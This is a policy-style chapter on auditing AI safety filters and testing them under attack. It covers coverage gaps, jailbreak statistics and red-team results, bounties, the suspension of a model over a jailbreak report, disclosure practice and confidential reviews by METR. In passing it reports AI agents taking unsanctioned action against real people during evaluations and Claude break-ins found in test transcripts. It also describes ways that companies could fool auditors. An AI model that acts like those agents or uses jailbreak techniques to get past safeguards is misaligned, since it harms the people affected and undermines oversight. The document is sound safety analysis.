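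Next, the auditor sends harmless prompts that should trigger the filter on each route. Antivirus companies have long used a similar test, the EICAR file, a short harmless string that they agree to detect as a virus so that customers can check that the scanner is on. An AI provider could publish such a string for each of its filters without revealing to attackers where the real boundary lies. The provider would have to send the string through the classifier itself, because a separate rule that recognised the string could keep working after the classifier had stopped.

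Without such a string, outsiders can test with harmless prompts that fall within the provider's safety margin. In August, for example, Fable 5 still passed ordinary professional questions about virology to another model, so such a question was a harmless trigger with a visible result. A wider margin makes this kind of test easier. Testers should first try their prompts on a route where the filter is known to work. They should also ask the provider's permission before sending hundreds of prompts, since account monitoring may flag the test as an attack.

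The strongest check compares, for each route, the number of requests the model served with the number on which the filter made a decision, including decisions to let the request pass. The contractor platforms averaged roughly 400,000 exchanges a day with no decisions from the biology filter, a gap that this check would have exposed on the first day.

The count of served requests has to come from a separate system, such as billing. Anthropic's flag had switched off logging as well as blocking, so anyone who compared the filter's decisions with its own log would have found a perfect match. The auditor should also match individual request IDs instead of totals. Suppose one route serves 1,000,000 requests and records 1,010,000 decisions because the software checked some requests twice, while another serves 10,000 and records none. Both totals are 1,010,000, even though the second route has no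 filter.

Finally, the auditor reviews the exemption flags. For every setting that can weaken a safeguard, the company should be able to show who may turn it on, why it exists, which safeguards it affects, when it expires and how much traffic carries it. The amount of traffic alone could have exposed the contractor gap, because the designers of an "internal" flag plainly didn't intend it to cover 50,000 outsiders. No single flag should be able to disable both a filter and the record that the filter was off. If a customer needs an exemption from blocking, the company can usually still count the requests, even under zero data retention, because counting them doesn't require the text.

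Another useful check is to stop the filter in a test copy of the system. If the model keeps answering, a crash in the real system could let traffic through unfiltered on a route that passed every other check.

### How many test prompts are enough

If a filter does not cover a share u of reachable traffic, the chance that n random tests all miss that share is (1 − u)ⁿ. For u = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sends 300 random prompts and sees the filter act on every one can therefore be fairly confident that less than 1% of reachable traffic is not covered. Ruling out a gap of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts.

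A random sample is difficult to get. Gaps usually follow a route or a setting, so 300 prompts from one account on claude.ai are close to one test repeated 300 times. It would be better to spread the prompts across models, sellers and interfaces. Five models, four sellers and three interfaces make up to 60 combinations, so 300 prompts are enough to test each one five times. This overrepresents routes with little traffic, so the 1% calculation no longer applies exactly, but it is much more likely to find a route with no filter at all.

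Triggers also fail sometimes. If a prompt sets off a working filter 95% of the time, about 15 of 300 will pass even with full coverage. When a prompt passes, the tester should send three different triggers on the same route and account. With no filter, all three would pass, but a working filter would miss all three only about once in 8,000 tries if its misses are independent.

None of these numbers apply to a private route. An outsider could have sent a million prompts through Anthropic's public products in early 2026, seen the filter act correctly each time, and reported full coverage while the contractors' traffic ran without it. More public tests would not have helped, because none of them could have reached that traffic. For contractors' platforms, internal tools and exempt customers, the evidence has to come from the company's counts and flags, or from someone who works there.

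### Models that people can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The provider's filters, account bans, usage limits and offline monitoring run on the provider's machines, so they don't cover downloaded copies. For example, Google can screen what people send to Gemini, but it can't see what someone does with a private copy of Gemma 3 27B. A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, though a user with modest skill can often remove them by further training.

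Distillation can have a similar effect without the developer's consent. Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's concern that a model trained on Claude's answers might gain some of Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If the company that trained the model publishes the weights, Anthropic can't apply its filter to the model or find out how people use it.

Many people use downloadable models through a hosting company, which may or may not add its own filters. Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name with quite different protection, so testing one doesn't show what the other filters. A customer who needs a filter has to ask the host which one it runs, then test it with a prompt that should trigger it.

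## Testing whether the safeguards hold under attack

A coverage audit can establish that a filter runs on a given route, but someone has to attack the filter to learn how well it resists people who want to get past it. The result means little without a record of who attacked which system, for how long and with what help.

### Planning the test

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a five-step procedure for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer first turns its policy into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, and the developer states which attackers it has in mind. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify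 the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence, or at least assess it. It also asks for "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other protections effective as attacks change.

For a single test, the plan could look like this:

| Step | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State the harm | What the safeguards must prevent, and for which attacker | Detailed help with a listed pathogen, for someone with a basic science degree |
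| Fix the version | Model, filters, route, account type and dates | The public API with all filters on, in the first week of March |
| Choose the testers | Their skills, and what the provider shows them | Six experienced red-teamers who can see which filter blocked them |
| Set the effort | Hours per person, and when to stop | 60 hours each |
| Define success | Number of questions, level of detail, who grades | Usable answers to six of eight questions, with a biologist as grader |
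| Report | Who hears about a finding, and how soon | The provider, within a day |
| Fix and retest | Which attacks to repeat, and which harmless prompts | The same attack, 200 variations of it and 1,000 ordinary biology questions |

The testers should agree on all of this before they start. If they define success afterwards, they can call almost any result a pass or a fail.

Companies often openly rely on tests of a different version from the one they deployed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies partly on attacks against early classifiers, and warns that the deployed ones may be less robust because they are smaller and have a lower target for false positives. Safeguards can also change after launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and added a new classifier at the end of that month, so a test from mid-July is no evidence about the system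 as it launched.

### How access changes the result

AISI, which had inside information from OpenAI, kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol up to its launch in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, found none in the week after launch. FAR.AI used the ordinary API and attacks chosen in advance, which it did not adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI had also worked on AISI's findings before FAR.AI began. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to resist attacks that people can assemble from public material, but a skilled team with inside information could get past its safeguards.

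Anthropic gives similar access to AISI and to its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of filters before launch, versions of the model with all, some or none of the protections, detailed lists of prohibited requests, and the classifiers' scores. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against versions with increasingly strong protections. They found several kinds of flaw this way, including one serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard architecture instead of patching that one exploit.

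Real attackers don't see classifier scores, so the hours these tests take understate how long a real attack would need. A jailbreak that takes a government team six hours with full access might take a criminal six months. But the weakness exists either way, and privileged access lets testers find it sooner. OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its own tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it let its internal red-teamers see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. One part of its automated attacks used about 200,000 GPU-hours on the target model alone, which would take a single chip about 23 years. These searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. The null result from the four private firms, which had less access, therefore didn't mean there was nothing to find.

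AISI's results over several years suggest that the best safeguards have become much stronger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across model generations. That rise is consistent with the 40-fold difference, since 40 times ten minutes is a little under seven hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

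But AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may become a worse measure of its strength. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, an attack that would take an expert six hours may instead take an evening of computing.

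Cyber tests by both Anthropic and AISI have reached real systems. AISI disclosed this year that AI agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A test plan should therefore also specify how the testers will isolate the model.

### What counts as a success

The FAR.AI study is a good example of setting criteria in advance. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They built 1,000 attacks by random combination, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. They tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

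| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

One person's experience raised the success rate 12-fold on Grok and more than 25-fold on Gemini, the two weaker models. Testers' skill can therefore matter more than the number of attempts, and a test report is incomplete without it.

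The graders also affect the result. FAR.AI used three automated graders to check whether an answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. When people labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the graders missed them evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the study probably undercounts successful attacks. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

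The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on how that cost is defined. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while a table in the technical report puts it at $206. The lower figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. The study gives the same minimum cost, about $14,200, for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, all cases where its random search found nothing. That minimum reflects how far the researchers searched, so it can't show which of these systems is stronger.

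OpenAI judged jailbreaks of Astra on whether they unlocked behaviour that the policies forbid and, if so, how much ability the model lost under the attack. This is sensible, because a jailbroken model that writes useless code is not much of a threat. But a finding of "no qualifying jailbreak" does not rule out attacks that unlocked forbidden behaviour but weakened the model too much to qualify.

Testing a safeguard on easy tasks can make it look weaker than it is. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple, and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

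### What it means to find nothing

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding flaws. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal ones.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so a null result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than:

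r = 3 / T

For 1,000 hours of testing, the upper limit is three universal jailbreaks, or one every 333 hours. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But at that limit, ten people working 100 hours each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The same rule applies to attack attempts. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attacks on Fable 5, so up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work as one. The researchers drew their sample from more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of those would be more than 300,000.

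The limit applies only to testers of the same skill. If beginners with no real chance of success put in 900 of the 1,000 hours, only 100 hours were useful. The limit for experts is then three successes per 100 hours, or one every 33 hours.

The formula also assumes that every hour is equally productive, which is doubtful for a task that people have to learn. Anthropic's experience in 2025 illustrates the problem. It invited 405 people to attack an early classifier system, and in more than 3,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak. The formula would put the rate at no more than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Anthropic then held a public challenge on another early version. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got answers to all eight questions. They needed about 50 hours on average, and none needed less than an estimated 33.

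Both the versions and the people testing them differed, but 3,000 hours is only about seven hours per person invited. Some surely worked much longer, but a group can accumulate a large total even if hardly anyone works long enough to succeed. If 1,000 people each gave up after ten hours, they would record 10,000 hours and find nothing, even if each could have broken the system in 40. Companies should therefore publish the distribution of hours per tester as well as the total.

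### What bounties add

Governments and specialist firms can supply a few very skilled testers, but a bounty brings in many more people, with unusual ideas that a small team might not have. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with higher payments for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. The company calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top payment would make $520 an hour.

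Testers' hourly pay falls as the safeguards improve. At one jailbreak every 333 hours, the same payment comes to $78 an hour, with a large risk of earning nothing. Good testers may leave, and the company then finds no jailbreaks partly because nobody capable is trying. Anthropic planned to watch for this by counting active participants and looking for black markets where a jailbreak might sell for more than the bounty.

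The bounty also tests offline monitoring. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the participants' traffic to see whether the classifiers flag people who get past the real-time filters. This is one of the few ways to measure what monitoring misses, because the company already knows that the traffic contains attacks. The detection rate would be worth publishing.

### Fixing a flaw without breaking something else

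A provider can usually repair a filter quickly. In 2025 Anthropic expected that adjusting a classifier would often take one to ten days, while a deeper flaw might need weeks or months of work on new defences. To test the quick method, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half. It had a model generate variations on the attacks in the older half, trained a new classifier on those variations, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the rate of wrong flags on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

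A retest therefore has to include harmless prompts as well as the original attack. It should also include older attacks, since a new filter may miss attacks that the old one caught. OpenAI reran historical jailbreaks on Astra and found no material regressions.

In an unusually concrete prediction about repairs, Anthropic said it expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its weapons filters to be available on no more than about 10 to 20% of days. This is much weaker protection than many readers might assume from the word "safeguard", but outsiders could check the prediction by recording when a working jailbreak becomes public and when it stops working.

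### Amazon's report and the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one test result took two of the most capable AI models offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The US government learned of the report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* describes a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The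 script first failed at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users got the model back the next day, after 19 days without it.

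Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts this figure is based on, or give a separate result for variations on the technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

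Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Several less capable models could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the researchers had got past the filters only within the safety margin, where the filters block work that is probably harmless. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

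Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and says Anthropic did not pay her. She called the result "the model working as intended" and argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Willison agreed, and thought that officials without technical knowledge had heard for months that such models were uniquely dangerous.

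The government's technical case is harder to assess because it isn't public, but there is a reasonable argument for it. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. If weaker models can find those flaws, the answers in the report were not dangerous, but the technique could still have been dangerous on difficult code, where Fable 5's underlying model is better than its rivals. The best test would have been to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

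On the public evidence, the finding looks minor and the suspension disproportionate, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Politics may also have influenced the suspension. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions. In September, less than three months after the suspension, it released Fable 5.1, which allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code. That work is close to what caused the suspension.

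### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Neither side in June had an agreed way to express how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

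| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
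| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores on each axis add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

Anthropic's published example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. If the same thing had happened in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been well above zero, even though the model did nothing different. If the technique worked only on this one flaw, its breadth would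 still be zero, which would hold the total down. But reviewers could raise the level anyway, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

Applying the scale to the Amazon report wouldn't have settled the dispute, but would have narrowed it to capability gain, which an experiment could measure. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report, the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. If the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos can find, the gain is high.

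Anthropic proposed the draft scale just after a dispute in which a low score would have helped the company, so it would be better if someone other than the provider did the scoring. Because the scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, the worst safeguards on the market could also set the standard for the rest. If a rival model that anyone can jailbreak for $58 counts as an existing tool, many jailbreaks of a well-defended model would score zero. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, and the weights might need to be quite different in biology, where a single good answer could matter more.

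### Who should hear about a flaw, and when

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it privately, publish after a delay, or publish everything at once.

| Route | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Attackers learn nothing from it | The company alone decides how serious the flaw is, and may be slow to fix it |
| Delayed publication | The company has time for a repair, and the public still finds out | The details may leak, or the repair may take longer than the delay |
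| Full publication | Anyone can check the claim immediately | Attackers can use the technique immediately |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have private channels for reporting flaws. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the US government about significant jailbreaks. OpenAI asks its testers for complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them. But customers may never learn about flaws that are reported privately. Even when the press covers a flaw, it may not name the system. The New York Times watched AISI's team get dangerous instructions from one system, but agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons.

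Full publication has a mixed record as evidence. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have defeated its protections and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that getting a model to drop its own refusals doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Some of the answers may have come from the fallback model, in which case even convincing screenshots of them would prove nothing about Fable 5. Readers had no good way to decide between the two accounts, so full publication created a risk without settling the question.

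FAR.AI used a version of the middle route. It gave the companies an unredacted report before release, published the results without the operational details, and offers the full text to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. This approach seems the best default because the public learns which systems failed and by how much, and qualified people can check the work.

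AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far the rules for reporting software flaws suit AI safeguards. One reason to keep the delay before publication short is that a provider can update a filter on its own servers for everyone, whereas millions of customers may have to install an ordinary software repair. Anthropic estimates that simple repairs take one to ten days, so two weeks would usually be enough for those, and perhaps three months for flaws that need a new design. The finder could then publish the affected version, the severity, the dates of the report and the repair, and the results of the retest, including false positives, while keeping the prompts private.

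A software flaw usually affects one product, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. FAR.AI found some techniques that worked on both Grok and Gemini. One company's fix doesn't protect the others, so whoever finds a jailbreak should tell every affected company before the disclosure period starts.

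## Confidential review by auditors and governments

In a confidential review, a company shows a reviewer its logs, thresholds and unredacted reports, and the reviewer publishes a conclusion without revealing them. People who report jailbreaks can do something similar on a much smaller scale by publishing a jailbreak's severity and keeping the prompts private. Confidential review may be the only outside evidence the public gets about traffic that outsiders can't reach, such as traffic on the contractors' platforms where Anthropic's biology filter didn't run.

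### From the scope to the published verdict

The reviewer and the company first agree on a question that the reviewer can answer from records, such as "Did the biology classifier run on every route in March, and who could switch it off?" "Are the safeguards adequate?" is too broad. They should also agree on the dates the review covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four weeks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and only the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

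Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit, took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, although it has accepted free model access and tokens from the companies it assesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to check that person's work.

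Reviewers' access varies widely. For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages withheld from the public, an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. By autumn, METR staff were working inside Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. To check a filter, a reviewer would want its live configuration, the raw logs, and time with the engineers who maintain it. A reviewer who has only written answers must assume that the company is honest. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its first review of this kind would not have been reliable if the developer had tried to game it.

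Reviewers also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, and in May they probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses. Each additional reviewer gives attackers another target, which is a good reason to have reviewers read the most sensitive logs on the company's own machines.

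The reviewer, not the company, should choose which records to examine. In a sound procedure, the company first hands over a complete list of record numbers, so that it can't remove any later, and the reviewer then draws a random sample. The reviewer can add records that are too important to leave to chance, such as every exemption flag. The list also needs checking against an independent count (the chapter on missed traffic explains how).

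Gathering records for a reviewer can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

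Finally, the two sides should agree on the permitted reasons for redactions, and who decides on them, before the reviewer finds anything embarrassing. In the spring exercise, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Every confidential review needs a statement like that, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the omitted material is a trade secret or the main reason to doubt the verdict.

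### METR's review of October 2026

On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, on the danger that its models might act harmfully on their own in important work. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, so they didn't inspect logs or test any systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

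Anthropic had rated the risk as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic could misjudge the safeguards. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it may not stay low as they improve, even if the monitoring stays the same.

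The doubt about Anthropic's methods also limits how much a reader can learn from the rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and a company's assessment would rate it "low" in 95% of cases where it is low and 40% of cases where it is high. A "low" rating should then raise the reader's confidence to about 90%. If the assessment would instead rate the risk "low" in 80% of cases where it is high, the same rating should raise confidence only to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader should ask how likely the assessment was to give a different rating if the risk were high.

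The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This can happen even if everything a company publishes is true. For example, a company might describe 50 test cases internally, of which its monitor caught 35, or 70%. If it publishes 20 of them, including 18 that the monitor caught, readers see a success rate of 90%, while the rate among the 30 withheld cases is 57%.

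Such a choice can have a legitimate security reason, because publishing a case the monitor missed shows attackers what it fails to catch. Security redactions will therefore tend to remove failures more often than successes. A reviewer can correct for this by giving the success rate for the full set of cases, without publishing any examples. Readers can learn from METR's review which way the evidence was skewed, but not by how much. They could not have learned the direction from Anthropic's public report.

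In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An outsider reading the published summary of the survey could hardly have found that mistake.

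### When the redactions cover the main evidence

A confidential review may leave readers little evidence for checking its verdict. In its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had and had not been able to discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

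Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The reason may have been innocent, but a company that can cancel part of an inspection midway has a lot of control over the result.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared a public claim with the private evidence behind it. Anthropic's public report in August had said AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as much less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator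 implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Confidential reviewers are probably best used to check whether the private record supports a published sentence as worded. They could do the same for claims about "all conversations" or "more than 95% of sessions".

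Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and outsiders could recognise a careless or overly friendly reviewer. She accepts that companies will need some redactions.

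Her argument is stronger for monitoring of a company's own models than for filters against misuse, because the most informative evidence about those filters is often a list of working attacks. Even for filters, a reviewer could publish how it drew the sample, how many cases it read and how many the filter missed without helping an attacker much.

### Audit levels, and how other auditors do it

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to campaign for independent audits of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, each giving more confidence than the one below. It calls for audits of the whole organisation, including internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, because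 an audit of one released product would miss much of the risk.

Level 1 roughly matches today's practice of limited outside testing with restricted access, according to The Decoder. Level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance, enough for governments that don't trust each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as the baseline for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's October review belongs near the bottom of this scale because it was based on a single document. Its later work inside Anthropic went deeper but was still far below Level 4, because the company could redact the results and cancel a check.

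At higher levels, auditors have to deal with deliberate deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI company could do the same by making a filter stricter on the accounts its auditors use. An auditor who samples past records of ordinary traffic is much harder to fool than one who sends test prompts.

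Information security has an established form of confidential audit that suits safeguards quite well. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Customers usually read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and the company can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, without the sensitive details.

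For an AI filter, a Type 1 report would confirm that the classifier existed and that its design made sense. A Type 2 report would require the auditor to look for periods when the classifier was off. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months, so a Type 2 audit could have found it, but only if its scope included the platforms. The audited company writes the system description, so an auditor who doesn't check it for missing routes will overlook the same ones the company did.

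Financial auditors also choose from a fixed set of opinions: clean, qualified with stated exceptions, or adverse. If they can't get enough evidence, they may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. AI reviewers write their verdicts in their own words, so one could call missing evidence a minor caveat while another calls the same gap a reason to withhold judgement. An agreed set of opinions would make such inconsistency less likely, and companies wouldn't have to reveal any secrets.

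Financial auditors also depend on their clients for payment, and some have missed enormous frauds. For public companies, US law tries to limit the damage by barring auditors from holding shares in a client, requiring the lead partner to rotate off after five years, and having a separate board inspect the audit firms. METR refuses payment, which is stricter than anything in that system, but no board inspects METR.

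### What the law requires

Most reviews so far have depended on the company's consent. Several laws now require companies to disclose some information, though often only to a public authority.

| Source of the duty | What the company must disclose, and to whom | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Technical documents to the EU's AI Office on request; under the code, also safety reports on the most powerful models and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, the power to fine on August 2, 2026 |
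| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and release reports to the public; serious incidents and summaries of risk from internal use to the state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework to the public; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
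| US consumer protection law | Documents and testimony that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Investigation under way |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of inspection in the table. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories are also expected to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, but they need to publish only a summary of their safety reports, and only where one is necessary. The amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which The National Law Review described in July 2026, concerned different rules.

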